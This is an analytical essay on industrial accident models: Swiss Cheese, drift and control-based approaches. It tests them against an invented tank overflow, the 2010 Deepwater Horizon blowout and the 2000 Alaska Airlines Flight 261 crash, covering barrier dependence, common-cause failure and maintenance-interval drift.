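# Swiss Cheese, drift and control-based accident models: what each explains, what each misses, and whether combining them helps

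## Three ways to explain an accident

An accident model is a general account of how accidents happen. Investigators in aviation, shipping, the chemical industry and health care all rely on one to decide what to look for, whether or not they name it. Much of the current debate concerns three families of models. Hole-based models attribute an accident to weaknesses in several defences that coincide. Drift-based models attribute it to small changes that make sense locally but wear away safety margins over time. Control-based models attribute it to inadequate enforcement of the limits that keep a system safe. Supporters of the three have criticised one another since the early 2000s, partly over what counts as a cause.

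### Models and methods

An investigator's accident model affects which evidence they collect and which facts they report as causes. Nancy Leveson illustrated this in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) with the 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The pilot asked for clearance to take an approach named Rozo and later typed "R" into the flight management system, which was providing navigation. The system used "R" for a different radio beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Nobody disputes the request or the entry, but Leveson listed seven ways of linking them, including a captain who skipped a check, an approach chart and a computer that used different identifiers for the same beacon, gaps in the airline's training, and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Logically, any one of these links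 fully explains the sequence, so an investigator whose model points to the crew can stop there and still have a complete explanation.

An analysis method is narrower than an accident model. It is a procedure, with steps and usually diagrams, for applying a model to a particular case. A model can become famous without one. The best-known hole-based model, the Swiss Cheese Model by the British psychologist James Reason, is a picture of slices with holes in them. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) reviews two decades of criticism of the model, including the recurring complaint that the picture gives users no tools for matching slices and holes to a real event. It also describes a 2005 survey in which Perneger showed the picture, without any text, to health professionals who were comfortable using the model. Most could say that a slice was a barrier and a hole a failure, but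 only 30% identified an active error, meaning a mistake by someone at the front line, as one of the holes.

Other researchers have since built methods on Reason's model, such as the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), a list of cause categories. An analysis may therefore go wrong because of the model, the method or the analyst, and a criticism of one does not necessarily apply to the others.

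### Causes, components and feedback

A sufficient cause makes the outcome inevitable, as long as nothing else relevant changes. A necessary cause, which lawyers call a "but-for" cause, is one without which the outcome would not have happened. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, explains the difference with a row of dominoes, where the fall of the first is sufficient for the fall of the last. By contrast, when an accident happens only because several defences failed, each failure was necessary but none was sufficient alone. Hopkins argues that prevention needs only necessary causes, because an investigator only has to find something that would have stopped this accident had it been different, and does not have to predict the future. He admits that every accident has endless necessary causes (for example, an injured worker would not have been injured if they had stayed at home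 that day) and would keep those that somebody can control.

That answer leaves a difficulty that the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen had already raised. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he argued that in many organisations, many people's normal efforts to save money and time create the conditions for an accident, which some ordinary variation in behaviour then sets off. If that trigger is removed, another will very likely set off an accident later. Leveson makes the same point with the Bhopal disaster of 1984, in which a pesticide plant in India released a cloud of toxic gas. A worker had left out a disk while a pipe was being washed. But by then cost cutting had also taken away refrigeration, maintenance and staff, and a similar leak had occurred the year before. The missing disk may well pass the but-for test for that December night, but putting it back would not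 have made the plant safe. But-for causes of the same accident can therefore differ greatly in how much future harm their removal prevents.

Engineers have traditionally looked for component failure, where a part, mechanical or human, did not do what its specification required. Leveson contrasts this with what the sociologist Charles Perrow named a "system accident", which arises from interactions between parts. Her example is a chemical reactor in England. Its programmers had instructions to make the computer respond to any fault in the plant by sounding an alarm and leaving every control as it was. Just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, a sensor signaled low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and left the controls unchanged, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened,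 and the contents escaped into the atmosphere. Every component, including the software, had worked as specified, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident.

The specification can fairly be called a failure by whoever wrote it, but if the word is used that broadly, every accident contains a failure, and finding one no longer helps an inspector decide where to look. Leveson concludes that safety is an emergent property of the whole system, meaning that it arises from interactions and cannot be determined by examining the parts one by one. An engineer can test a valve on a bench and state its reliability, which is the probability that it will behave as specified for a given time under given conditions. To judge whether the valve is safe, the engineer also needs to know the plant around it.

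Feedback is information about the effect of an action that returns to whoever took it, so that they can correct the next one. Thermostats and regulators both depend on it. As Rasmussen put it, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." Organisations tend to get much better feedback about efficiency than about safety. Sidney Dekker observes in *Why we need new accident models* (2004) that an airline can measure an early arrival at once, but nobody can easily measure how much safety was given up to achieve it. If the aircraft landed without incident, people conclude that the decision was safe, and they may be wrong.

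### Holes, drift and control

In a hole-based model, an accident happens when a hazard gets through several barriers because their weaknesses, or holes, happen to line up. A barrier is any defence; Reason (2000), in *Human error*, includes alarms, automatic shutdowns, surgeons, pilots and written procedures. A hole in one barrier normally does no harm, because the next barrier holds. Some holes come from active failures, the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, weaknesses that designers or managers created earlier and that can lie dormant for years. Reason advises looking for latent conditions, because people can find and repair them before an accident happens.

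In a drift-based model, an accident is the end of a long movement towards danger that hardly anyone noticed. Dekker attributes this movement to scarcity and competition, which influence many small daily trade-offs, and he stresses that normal people make these trade-offs while doing normal work. Rasmussen thought that several well-known disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, came from this kind of drift and not from independent failures that happened to coincide. Layers of defence can help to hide the drift, because when one layer fails and the others hold, nothing visible happens and nobody learns that the safety margin has shrunk.

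A control-based model treats an accident as the violation of a safety constraint, a limit the system must stay within to avoid harm. This can happen even when nothing has broken. The best-known version is Leveson's STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). An investigator using it asks which constraint was violated and why the people, organisations and machines responsible for enforcing it did not do so. These controllers form a hierarchy, called the control structure, in which commands travel down and feedback travels up. The investigator therefore examines management decisions and software in the same way as a valve.

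### From dominoes to control structures

The usual starting point is H. W. Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention*, first published in 1931. Hopkins quotes the domino passage from the second edition (1941), and *A Review of Accident Modelling Approaches for Complex Critical Sociotechnical Systems* (Qureshi, 2008) dates the theory to the 1940s. Heinrich lined up five dominoes, each of which knocks over the next: social environment and ancestry; fault of person; unsafe act together with mechanical or physical hazard; accident; injury. He advised engineers to concentrate on the third. He conceded that real events do not follow this sequence very well, because a careless person may not act unsafely and an unsafe act may hurt nobody.

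In the 1970s the British sociologist Barry Turner traced the origins of accidents back years before they happened. According to the article *Barry Turner*, his sequence begins with an organisation that has accepted beliefs about its hazards. The organisation then passes through an "incubation period" in which events at odds with those beliefs accumulate unnoticed. In 1984 Perrow published a study of accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In Qureshi's summary, Perrow held that two features make a technology prone to accidents: interactions complex enough to surprise designers and operators, and tight coupling, where trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene.

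Writers have linked Turner's idea of an incubation period to both the Swiss Cheese model and drift. Pidgeon and O'Leary (2000), in *Man-made disasters*, describe the period as one of latent errors, which is close to Reason's vocabulary, and Larouzee and Le Coze think Reason may have adapted Turner's idea. *Drifting into failure* (2014) connects the same period with gradually rising, unrecognised risk. Reason's diagram began in a pub one evening in 1987, when John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew overlapping planes on a paper napkin to represent a plant's layers of defence, and Reason added the holes.

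Both of the newer families draw on Rasmussen, who began in control engineering and returned to it after decades of work on human error. Dekker took up his idea of migration towards danger. Leveson took up his idea of safety as a control task and extended it from government and management, where Rasmussen had mainly applied it, down to the equipment. The drift and control families therefore overlap. Leveson writes at length about adaptation under cost pressure, and Rasmussen's remedy for drift is better control. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel sorts models differently, into simple linear, complex linear and systemic ones. Qureshi follows this scheme and puts both Rasmussen's and Leveson's models in the systemic class.

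Leveson has called the Swiss Cheese Model "simply another version of Heinrich's Domino Model" (quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze). Hopkins, in a volume honouring Reason, replies that this confuses sufficient with necessary causes. He seems right about this, because a falling domino knocks down the next one, whereas a failed barrier normally leaves the next one standing. Leveson's other objection, that the model assumes barriers fail independently, is harder to dismiss. Hopkins grants in a footnote that real barriers often don't fail independently, but says this is no fault of the model. That may be so, but an investigator who counts holes can still miss a common-cause failure, in which several barriers fail for the same reason, such as the cost pressure Rasmussen describes.

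### One overflow, three explanations

In an invented case, a plant stores solvent in a tank. A gauge shows the level in the control room, a separate alarm should sound when the tank is 90% full, and an operator closes the inlet valve at the end of each transfer. One night the tank overflows. Investigators learn that the gauge had stuck at 70%, that a technician had switched off the alarm some months earlier, and that the operator, busy with two other transfers, glanced at the gauge and did not notice that the reading had stopped rising.

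An analyst looking for holes would find three: the faulty gauge, the switched-off alarm and the operator's inattention. Each passes the but-for test, since the spill would not have happened without it. The analyst would recommend fixing the gauge, switching the alarm back on and relieving the operator, and perhaps adding a fourth barrier, such as a float switch that shuts the valve automatically.

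An analyst looking for drift asks for the records of the past five years. Staff once filled the tank to 80%, inspected the gauge every month and worked nights in pairs. Managers then raised the limit to 92% so that the tank could take a whole delivery. The alarm now sounded during every normal transfer, which is why the technician silenced it. After years without a fault, gauge inspections went from monthly to twice-yearly, and the second operator moved to the day shift. Every step saved something and none led to a spill. On this reading a new gauge leaves the pressure where it was. The repair is to bring the fill limit back down, to chart the limit, the inspection intervals and the silenced alarms over years, and to make somebody judge the accumulated change instead of the latest step. (A neighbouring plant might have made the same changes and never spilled a drop, so the analyst also has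 to show that these ones used up the margin.)

A control-based analyst starts from the constraint that inflow must stop before the liquid reaches the rim. The operator had to enforce it using a process model (a mental picture of the tank) based on a single gauge reading. A flow meter on the pump recorded how much solvent had gone in, but nobody had arranged to compare the two instruments. The technician could silence an alarm without telling the operator or the shift manager. The analyst would fix this with a valve that closes whenever the gauge and flow meter disagree, and a rule that no transfer starts while an alarm is off without the shift manager's approval.

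Now suppose that nothing breaks. The gauge is accurate, the alarm sounds, the operator responds within the six minutes the procedure allows, and the valve closes in the two minutes it was designed to take. The full response can therefore take eight minutes. The space above the alarm point holds 5 cubic metres, which the old pump filled in ten minutes at 0.5 cubic metres a minute. A new pump delivers 1 cubic metre a minute and fills it in five. The tank overflows, yet an inspector who tests the gauge, alarm and operator separately will pass all three. A hole-based analyst could still call the alarm setting a latent condition, because Reason includes design deficiencies in that category, but would first have to think of checking the alarm against the pump. The control-based analyst finds the problem sooner, because the constraint concerns the timing of the whole loop.

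The explanations also differ in how hard they are to establish. Investigators can determine the condition of three barriers on one night through inspection and a few interviews. Showing drift takes years of records, which a drifting organisation may not have kept. A control-based account requires the analyst to find out who could give which orders and who received which information, including people who were nowhere near the tank. For any analysis of a real accident, we can therefore ask what investigators found with the model that they would otherwise have missed, what evidence they needed to find it, and what they overlooked because they were using that model.

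## Deepwater Horizon, 2010: failed barriers

On the evening of 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico onto the *Deepwater Horizon*, the floating rig that had drilled it. Explosions killed 11 people and injured 17. The rig burned for 36 hours and sank, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. BP, which operated the well, published its own investigation that September and summarised it in a drawing of eight slices with holes in them, adapted from James Reason's Swiss Cheese Model. The investigation is therefore a detailed example of explaining an accident by the holes in its barriers. The accident is also a hard case for the model, because several barriers failed for connected reasons.

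### How the model took shape

Reason came to accidents from the study of everyday slips. Larouzee and Le Coze quote his story of making tea one afternoon in the early 1970s, when a hungry cat howled at him and he spooned cat food into the teapot. The mistake interested him because it was not random, since he had been doing two similar jobs at once. In the 1980s, official reports on disasters such as Chernobyl began to cover the organisation as well as the operator's slip, and Reason followed. In 1988 he compared an organisation's hidden weaknesses, which became the Swiss Cheese model's latent conditions, to pathogens in a body. These weaknesses do no harm alone, but they accumulate, and senior people can create more of them than junior people can.

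John Wreathall, the nuclear engineer who drew the planes on the pub napkin in 1987, gave Reason a picture of a properly working organisation with five layers: senior decision-makers, line managers, preconditions such as trained staff and sound equipment, productive work, and defences. Reason then asked how each layer could go wrong. So in the version he published in 1990, most of the slices are levels of an organisation, and only the last consists of barriers. Wreathall also persuaded him to replace "latent errors" with "latent conditions", arguing that a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake.

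By 1997, all the slices in Reason's model represented defences. His book of that year contains two drawings of the model, which Hopkins calls the elaborated and streamlined versions. The elaborated version shows a row of barriers between a hazard and the resulting losses. Below the barriers, a triangle leads from organisational factors through workplace conditions to unsafe acts. A separate path runs from the organisation directly to the barriers, for accidents in which nobody at the front line did anything unsafe. Hopkins gives the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia* as examples. The streamlined version, which became better known, shows the slices and holes without the triangle. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air safety investigation bureau, came up with the cheese image, and Reason did not make full use of it until his 2000 article.

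Reason claimed less for the Swiss Cheese model than many of its users do. In 1997 he warned that investigators might have gone too far in tracing accidents to decisions remote in time and place. In 2006 he wrote that no crucial experiment could refute the model, and that it "was never intended to be a scientific model on that level". He valued it as a way to picture how unsafe acts and latent conditions combine to breach defences. If no accident could contradict the model, an accident that fits it is not evidence for it. A case such as Macondo can only show whether the model helps people find or understand something useful.

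### Eight barriers at Macondo

Transocean owned the rig and drilled the well for BP, and Halliburton supplied the cement. The well lay under 1,500 metres of water and reached a total depth of about 5,600 metres. BP planned to seal it and return later to produce oil. During drilling, a column of heavy fluid called mud holds back the oil and gas by pressing down harder than they press up. To leave the well, the crew had to replace the upper part of the mud with lighter seawater, so something else had to hold back the oil and gas. BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010) presents eight barriers, and this section follows its order.

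The first failed barrier was the cement in the annulus, the gap between the steel casing and the rock. Halliburton had lightened it with nitrogen bubbles because heavier cement could have fractured the weak rock at the bottom of the well. A laboratory that BP hired could not make a stable foam with more than 50% nitrogen at the injection pressure, but the job needed 55% to 60%. BP concluded that nitrogen had probably separated from the cement and let oil and gas through. However, the laboratory tested only a similar mixture, because BP's team did not have Halliburton's actual ingredients.

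The shoe track, at the foot of the casing, had its own cement and a collar containing two check valves to stop fluid from coming up. Oil and gas got past both the cement and the valves. BP listed several ways they might have failed but could not establish which had happened.

The third barrier was a negative-pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside the well and watches for anything flowing in. Witnesses reported that 15 barrels of fluid came back, but BP later calculated that only 3.5 should have. Pressure in the drill pipe then climbed to 1,400 pounds per square inch. A second pipe into the same well, the kill line, showed no flow, perhaps because debris had blocked it or somebody had left a valve closed. The crew and BP's supervisors on the rig relied on the kill line reading and attributed the drill-pipe pressure to a "bladder effect", which BP could find no evidence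 for. BP's guidelines for the test did not state what result would count as a failure.

Monitoring the well was the fourth barrier. After accepting the test, the crew went back to pumping seawater, and according to BP's modelling, oil and gas began entering the well again at about 20:52. Signs of this appear in the recorded data from 20:58. By 21:08, about 39 more barrels had come out of the well than had gone in. Over the next six minutes, with the pumps off, drill-pipe pressure rose by 246 pounds per square inch. The crew first acted at about 21:41, when mud was already spilling onto the rig floor. People on the rig had been busy sending mud to a supply ship and preparing the next job, and from about 21:10 the returning fluid bypassed one of the flow meters.

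The fifth barrier was the crew's response. They closed a ring-shaped seal in the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, but the seal leaked for about five minutes and gas had already risen past it. They sent the flow to the mud gas separator, a vessel for removing small amounts of gas from mud, although piping it over the side would probably have carried most of the gas clear of the rig. The separator was the sixth barrier. The flow overwhelmed it, and its main vent, which curved downwards, blew gas onto the deck.

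The fire and gas system, the seventh barrier, sounded its alarms, but the engine-room fans did not stop automatically when it detected gas. They probably drew gas into the engine rooms, where at least one engine raced and became a possible source of ignition. BP thinks the designers chose this arrangement so that a false alarm would not cut the power that kept the rig in position. This is a good example of Wreathall's point that a reasonable decision can still leave a weakness.

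The last barrier was the blowout preventer's emergency functions, which all relied on one component, the blind shear ram, to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. The explosions very likely destroyed the cables that carried the crew's command. An automatic system needed at least one of two control pods to work, but after the accident the blue pod was found to have too little battery charge and the yellow pod a faulty valve. A remotely operated vehicle seems to have closed the ram about 33 hours after the explosions, but the well kept flowing.

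Most of the holes in BP's diagram are easy to sort into active failures and latent conditions, although the diagram does not label them that way. The active failures were accepting the test, missing the inflow and choosing the separator. The cement recipe, the vague guidelines, the vent, the fans and the pods were latent conditions in place before that evening, so an analyst who looked only at the crew's actions would have missed more than half of the failures.

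It is less clear whether the Swiss Cheese Model helped BP's team reach any of its eight findings. The team says it used BP's investigation procedure, a chronology and fault trees, which branch backwards from an event to its possible causes. It appears to have brought in the slices when it needed to present the findings on one page, and they do that well.

BP also used only part of the model, drawing the row of barriers without the triangle underneath. The team criticised Transocean's maintenance and its own engineers' assessment of risk, but left wider "systemic issues" to possible further work. BP had an interest in where the inquiry ended. According to PBS's *8 Key Failures Led to Gulf Oil Spill, BP Report Says* (2010), the company blamed Halliburton and Transocean for many of the problems, which angered both. The Miami Herald (2010) quoted Transocean's reply that BP had made "a series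 of cost-saving decisions that increased risk". BP could have used Reason's model to investigate those decisions, but its drawing looks complete without them.

### When barriers fail together

Several barriers are safer than one because their failure rates multiply if they fail independently, meaning that the failure of one does not change the chance that the others fail. For example, if three independent barriers each fail on 10% of the occasions when a hazard reaches them, all three fail together on one occasion in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

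Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a power cut, disables all three barriers on 5% of occasions. If each barrier still fails 10% of the time overall, it must fail independently on about 5.3% of the remaining occasions. The chance that all three fail together is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5%, which is 50 times as high as before. An inspector who tests each barrier separately would still measure a 10% failure rate.

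Common-cause failure also changes which repairs are worth making. Adding a fourth barrier on the same power supply leaves the chance that all the barriers fail at 5%. Eliminating every separate fault in the three barriers also leaves it at 5%, although that would halve each one's failure rate. A fourth barrier that had its own power and still failed 10% of the time would bring the chance down to about 0.5%. An inspector who finds one barrier out of action has a 10% chance of finding a given second one out of action if the barriers are independent, but about a 53% chance if they share the cause. After a near miss, the barriers that nobody had to rely on are therefore worth checking too.

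BP's findings include several dependencies between the barriers at Macondo, although the diagram shows them as eight separate slices. Nitrogen escaping from the annulus cement may have contaminated the cement in the shoe track. The fire and gas system should have helped to prevent the explosions, which knocked out one of the emergency controls for the blowout preventer. BP acknowledges that these controls were "not fully independent".

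Hopkins (2022), in *Decisões desastrosas*, the Portuguese edition of his 2012 book *Disastrous Decisions*, adds that the barriers also depended on one another through what people believed about them. At 05:45 on the day of the blowout, the team declared the cement job a success. It therefore skipped a further evaluation of the cement, and the contractors standing by to do it left by helicopter at 11:00. At about 20:00 the crew decided the well had passed its pressure test. According to Hopkins, nobody was monitoring the well in the last hour before the blowout.

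JPT's *Risk management*, a summary of the book in a petroleum engineers' journal, reports that the early-morning declaration was based on as much mud coming out of the well as had gone in. That was a reason to think that the cement had not leaked into the rock, but it did not show whether the foam was stable. BP's written practice called for cement to reach 1,000 feet above the oil and gas, and required a "proven cement evaluation technique" if the planned height was lower. BP's engineers had planned for 500 feet, and its investigators decided that the mud returns did not qualify as such a technique.

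According to the version of the summary published by the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), the cement, its evaluation and the pressure test were not independent, so their joint failure was not bad luck. The link between the cement and its evaluation is well documented. The team skipped the evaluation because they thought the cement was good. The link to the pressure test is harder to prove. People who already trusted the cement may have been readier to accept a strange explanation for the pressure, but the kill line also showed no flow, which could have misled someone with no opinion about the cement.

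Adding a barrier can also make the existing ones less reliable, if people count on it to catch their mistakes. Human Factors 101's *Macondo (Deepwater Horizon)* concludes from the investigations that people took risks with every barrier, partly because they assumed that the others would catch any problem. *Safety barriers* (2014) argues that organisational influences can also spread from one barrier to the next through groupthink and confirmation bias. The paper reinterprets Hopkins's account of the cement job, the pressure test and the monitoring using the same evidence, so it does not independently confirm his account.

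### Which criticisms hold

In a footnote to his 2023 essay, Hopkins defends the Swiss Cheese model on the question of dependent barriers, but adds that the collapse of one barrier sometimes does cause the rest to collapse. He cites his own chapter on Macondo as an example. In the Portuguese edition, that chapter is titled "Efeito dominó" (domino effect), which is awkward because the essay sets out to refute Leveson's claim that the model is a row of dominoes.

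Her claim is still wrong as she stated it. Bad cement did not force the crew to misread the pressure test, and a correct reading would have stopped the job whatever anyone thought of the cement. But a failure at one barrier can make failure at the next more likely, and the familiar drawing doesn't show this because no line connects the holes that the arrow passes through. Reason's more elaborate drawing represents common causes better, since it can show a single organisational factor weakening several barriers, but it doesn't show how a result at one barrier can mislead the people at the next.

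Hopkins quotes other criticisms of the Swiss cheese model from Leveson's later work. Leveson says the model assumes a single root cause, but its users look for several failures, and BP's team reported eight. Leveson also says it overlooks foundations laid years before an accident, but the model includes these as latent conditions. A third criticism is that the model emphasises human error. Hopkins replies that Reason traced unsafe acts back to the workplace and the organisation, and allowed for accidents without unsafe acts. That is true of the more detailed drawing, but someone using only the slices could stop at the misread test without asking why the crew misread it.

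Leveson's remaining criticism is that the model discounts systemic factors, but she and Hopkins seem to mean different things by "systemic". Hopkins replies that organisational factors are systemic, which is a good answer if the word refers to managers and policies. Leveson is also concerned with harm caused by interactions between parts that all work as specified, as in the English reactor. The engine-room fans on the *Deepwater Horizon* come close to this, because they ran as designed and the engines they served kept the rig in place. An analyst can call the design a hole after the explosion. To find it beforehand, somebody has to think about gas, ventilation and the rig's position together, and searching through the barriers one at a time does not encourage that.

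Dekker's criticism is more philosophical. In *Safety Differently* (2015), he places the model in a "Cartesian-Newtonian" tradition in which causes match their effects in size, complete knowledge of the present would reveal the future, and mind is separate from matter. Hopkins objects that Newton's third law is about forces and does not imply that a disaster needs an equally large cause. A light pull on a trigger, for example, can kill somebody. He answers the point about prediction with his but-for argument again. As for mind and matter, he says users of the model would readily trace a misread dial to poor lighting, a physical cause of a mental error.

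These are good replies, but they don't address a simpler complaint. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, Dekker worries that people who think of a system as a set of independent parts will improve the parts and neglect the whole. In the three-barrier example, engineers who did this could halve every failure rate and still have all three barriers fail together on one occasion in 20.

Dekker and Hopkins also disagree about hindsight. Dekker thinks investigators who know the outcome judge people unfairly. Hopkins agrees when the purpose is to assign blame, but argues that hindsight helps prevention by letting investigators see what the people involved could not. The pressure test partly supports both views. A pressure of 1,400 pounds per square inch looks like an obvious warning after the blowout, but at the time the driller and his superior said they had seen the same effect before. The label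 "active failure" correctly marks where the defence gave way, but it does not explain why experienced people found that explanation convincing.

Larouzee and Le Coze think critics have focused almost entirely on the cheese picture of 2000 and ignored Reason's other versions. One version, from 1995, which Reason soon abandoned, defines an accident as a loss of control over risks and uses two-way arrows to show feedback, so it is close to Leveson's approach. Their argument is a fair defence of Reason as a theorist, but it is less useful as a defence of the model in practice, because people mostly use the picture of slices, as BP did. Later methods, including HFACS and an Australian adaptation of the model, give investigators some of the guidance the picture lacks.

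None of the drawings explains why holes open and move. Reason wrote in 2000 that the holes in real defences, unlike those in cheese, are always opening, closing and shifting. He attributed them to active failures and latent conditions, but that does not explain why more holes appear on one rig than on another, or in one year than in the next.

When the blowout preventer later used at Macondo came to the surface in December 2007, the batteries in its blue pod were fully depleted. After the blowout, the pod's battery charge was again too low. Transocean's policy required a test of the automatic system before the preventer went down to the well, but BP found no indication that anybody had done it. BP's diagram includes all of this in one hole in the eighth slice. The cause may have been poor record-keeping, pressure to save money, or a schedule that, as Hopkins notes, had already slipped badly.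 To choose between these explanations, an investigator would have to examine several years of maintenance records and budgets.

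## Alaska Airlines Flight 261, 2000: gradual loss of margin

On 31 January 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-83 flying from Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, to San Francisco and Seattle crashed into the Pacific Ocean off California, killing all 88 people on board. The screw that set the angle of the tail had pulled free of its nut because the nut's threads had worn away. In *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) listed the changes the airline had made since 1985 to how often it greased the screw and checked the nut for wear. Few accidents have such a detailed record of the preceding years, so this one is a fair test of whether drift-based models can explain how holes in the defences develop.

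### Three boundaries and two pressures

Jens Rasmussen drew his 1997 model as a space enclosed by three boundaries. An organisation that crosses the boundary of economic failure goes out of business. One that crosses the boundary of unacceptable workload overloads its people and equipment. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, beyond which work is unsafe and accidents happen. Between the boundaries, people have some freedom in how they do their jobs and use it to experiment.

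Their experiments tend to go in one direction. Competition leads managers to look for cheaper ways of working, which moves the organisation away from economic failure. Workers look for easier ways, which moves it away from excessive workload. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an online introduction to the model, explains that both pressures push the work towards the boundary of acceptable performance. The organisation moves closer to an accident unless somebody resists these pressures, such as a safety department, a regulator or alert front-line staff.

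Managers can see losses in the accounts, and overworked people complain, but the boundary of acceptable performance is harder to see. Accidents are rare and often come from combinations of events that nobody has met before, so an organisation has little evidence of where the boundary lies. The boundary also moves. New technology can shift it either way, and a major accident usually makes everyone more cautious for a while. If an organisation uses up the slack that normally absorbs surprises, a modest disturbance may suddenly carry it across the boundary. The safety researcher Richard Cook called this "going solid".

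### Why nobody notices

Rasmussen's model explains the direction of the movement. Dekker, who calls this movement "drift into failure", argues that the people involved do not notice it because each change is small and they judge it against the previous one. If greasing a part every 1,000 hours has caused no trouble, 1,200 hours seems a modest step. Once 1,200 has caused no trouble either, it becomes the standard for judging 1,600.

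This is a problem for incident reporting, which depends on people recognising that something unusual has happened. Dekker's example is the mechanics who greased the screw on Alaska's aircraft at night, outdoors, in the basket of a lift truck, reaching through a small panel that blocked their view. They always did the job this way, so they had no incident to report. He concludes that in very safe industries, normal work comes before an accident, not a series of incidents.

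Dekker also argues that the organisations meant to prevent accidents take part in the drift. Regulators, manufacturers and airlines set maintenance intervals together in committees. They all had incomplete information, and each decision made sense to the people who made it. He accepts that a hole-based model can list the resulting weaknesses accurately, but objects that it leaves out how they built up.

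### A worn nut

On the MD-80 series, which includes the MD-83, a motor turns a vertical screw through a nut to raise or lower the front of the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The screw and nut form the jackscrew assembly. The nut is made of softer metal than the screw, so it takes nearly all the wear. Its threads carry about 5,000 pounds, and no other part can do their job. The nut has two interlocking threads, but the NTSB found that they gave no redundancy against wear. The same lack of grease wears down both, which makes this a common-cause failure.

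As Flight 261 climbed through 23,400 feet, the damaged threads jammed. The pilots flew by hand for almost two hours, then with the autopilot. When the captain ran the trim motor again, the jam released and the aircraft dived from about 31,000 feet. The crew recovered, but about ten minutes later the last parts holding the stabiliser gave way. About 90% of the threads' thickness had worn away before the rest sheared. Since the last measurement, in September 1997, the nut had worn at an average of 0.012 inches per 1,000 flight hours, 12 times the expected rate.

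The investigators found no usable grease on the working part of the screw. They tested and rejected several other explanations for the wear, including grit, a badly finished screw and a new brand of grease that Alaska had introduced without proper testing. In laboratory tests, the nut's metal wore about ten times as fast without grease as with it. The NTSB concluded that mechanics had missed or poorly performed at least the last scheduled greasing, in September 1999, and probably earlier ones.

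A second defence, the "end play check", should have caught the wear. Mechanics load the stabiliser and measure how far the screw moves within the nut. The manufacturer allowed up to 0.040 inches. Alaska did the greasing and the end play check as part of larger maintenance packages called A, B and C checks, with A the most frequent and C the least. The table lists every change to the two intervals from 1985 until the accident, including one that made greasing more frequent.

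| Date | Task | Interval in flight hours | Change and recorded justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1987 | Greasing | 700 to 500 | Moved from every second B check to every B check |
| July 1988 | Greasing | 500 to 1,000 | Alaska abolished B checks and moved the task to every eighth A check; NTSB could not establish the justification |
| By July 1988 | End play check | 5,000 to about 6,400 | C checks moved from every 2,500 hours to every 13 months; NTSB found no record of the justification |
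| February 1991 | Greasing | 1,000 to 1,200 | A checks moved from every 125 hours to every 150; justification not established |
| December 1994 | Greasing | 1,200 to 1,600 | A checks moved to every 200 hours; justification not established |
| April 1996 | End play check | About 6,400 to 9,550 | C checks moved to every 15 months; Alaska submitted defect records from five aircraft |
| July 1996 | Greasing | 1,600 to about 2,550 | Became a separate task every 8 months; Alaska cited the manufacturer's new interval of 3,600 hours |

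### Why each step looked safe

In 1991 and 1994, the interval for greasing the jackscrew grew because the A checks moved further apart, while the rule remained "every eighth A check". Similarly, the end play check stayed at every second C check from 1985 until the accident. People scheduling a whole package of maintenance had no particular reason to think about the jackscrew.

Setting limits in months hid more of the increase, because wear depends on flying time and Alaska's aircraft were flying more each month. In 1988, 26 months between end play checks meant about 6,400 flight hours. By 1996, the same 26 months would have meant about 8,300. So about 60% of the increase in flight hours between checks over those years came from busier aircraft, without any maintenance decision. Alaska was the only US airline to set either interval in months without also setting a limit in flight hours.

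The jackscrews showed little sign of trouble, and Alaska did not replace one until June 1999. In 1991 the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, published a survey of airlines that flew the MD-80 or its predecessor, the DC-9. MD-80 operators greased the jackscrew every 804 hours on average and reported 0.0013 inches of wear per 1,000 hours. DC-9 operators greased theirs every 1,329 hours and reported slightly less wear, 0.0011 inches. These figures were averages, which can hide a few nuts that are wearing out fast, but a reader could easily have concluded from them that less frequent greasing did no harm.

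The evidence Alaska submitted in 1996 had a similar weakness. Its staff reviewed defects on five aircraft out of a little over 40 and shortened the intervals for two other greasing tasks as a result, but they did not consider the end play check separately. Five aircraft are too few to reveal an uncommon fault reliably. After the accident, investigators knew of three jackscrews that had worn abnormally fast in Alaska's fleet of 34 MD-80s. If three aircraft in 34 have a fault, a random sample of five will miss all three about 61% of the time.

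The last increase in the greasing interval, to 2,550 hours, looked cautious because the manufacturer's new figure was 3,600. That figure came from an industry review that had lengthened the interval for the whole C-check package. The official who chaired the review testified that reliability data supported the change, but the review had not analysed each task or considered the manufacturer's earlier recommendation of 600 to 900 hours. The engineers responsible for the design did not know about the new figure. Alaska justified its increase with the 3,600-hour figure, and the inspector from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, accepted it.

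These changes removed the airline's margin for missed greasings. The NTSB noted that on most of Alaska's MD-80s, one greasing protected the nut for the full 2,550 hours. It did not apply this finding to the earlier schedules, but the same limit can be used to compare them. When greasing was due every 500 hours, mechanics could miss four in a row and still grease the nut within 2,550 hours. At 1,000 or 1,200 hours, they could miss one. At 1,600 hours, a single miss left a gap of 3,200 hours, and at 2,550 it left 5,100. Grease may last longer than 2,550 hours, but nobody had shown that it did. As long as mechanics did every job properly, the jackscrews would have been equally healthy under all these schedules.

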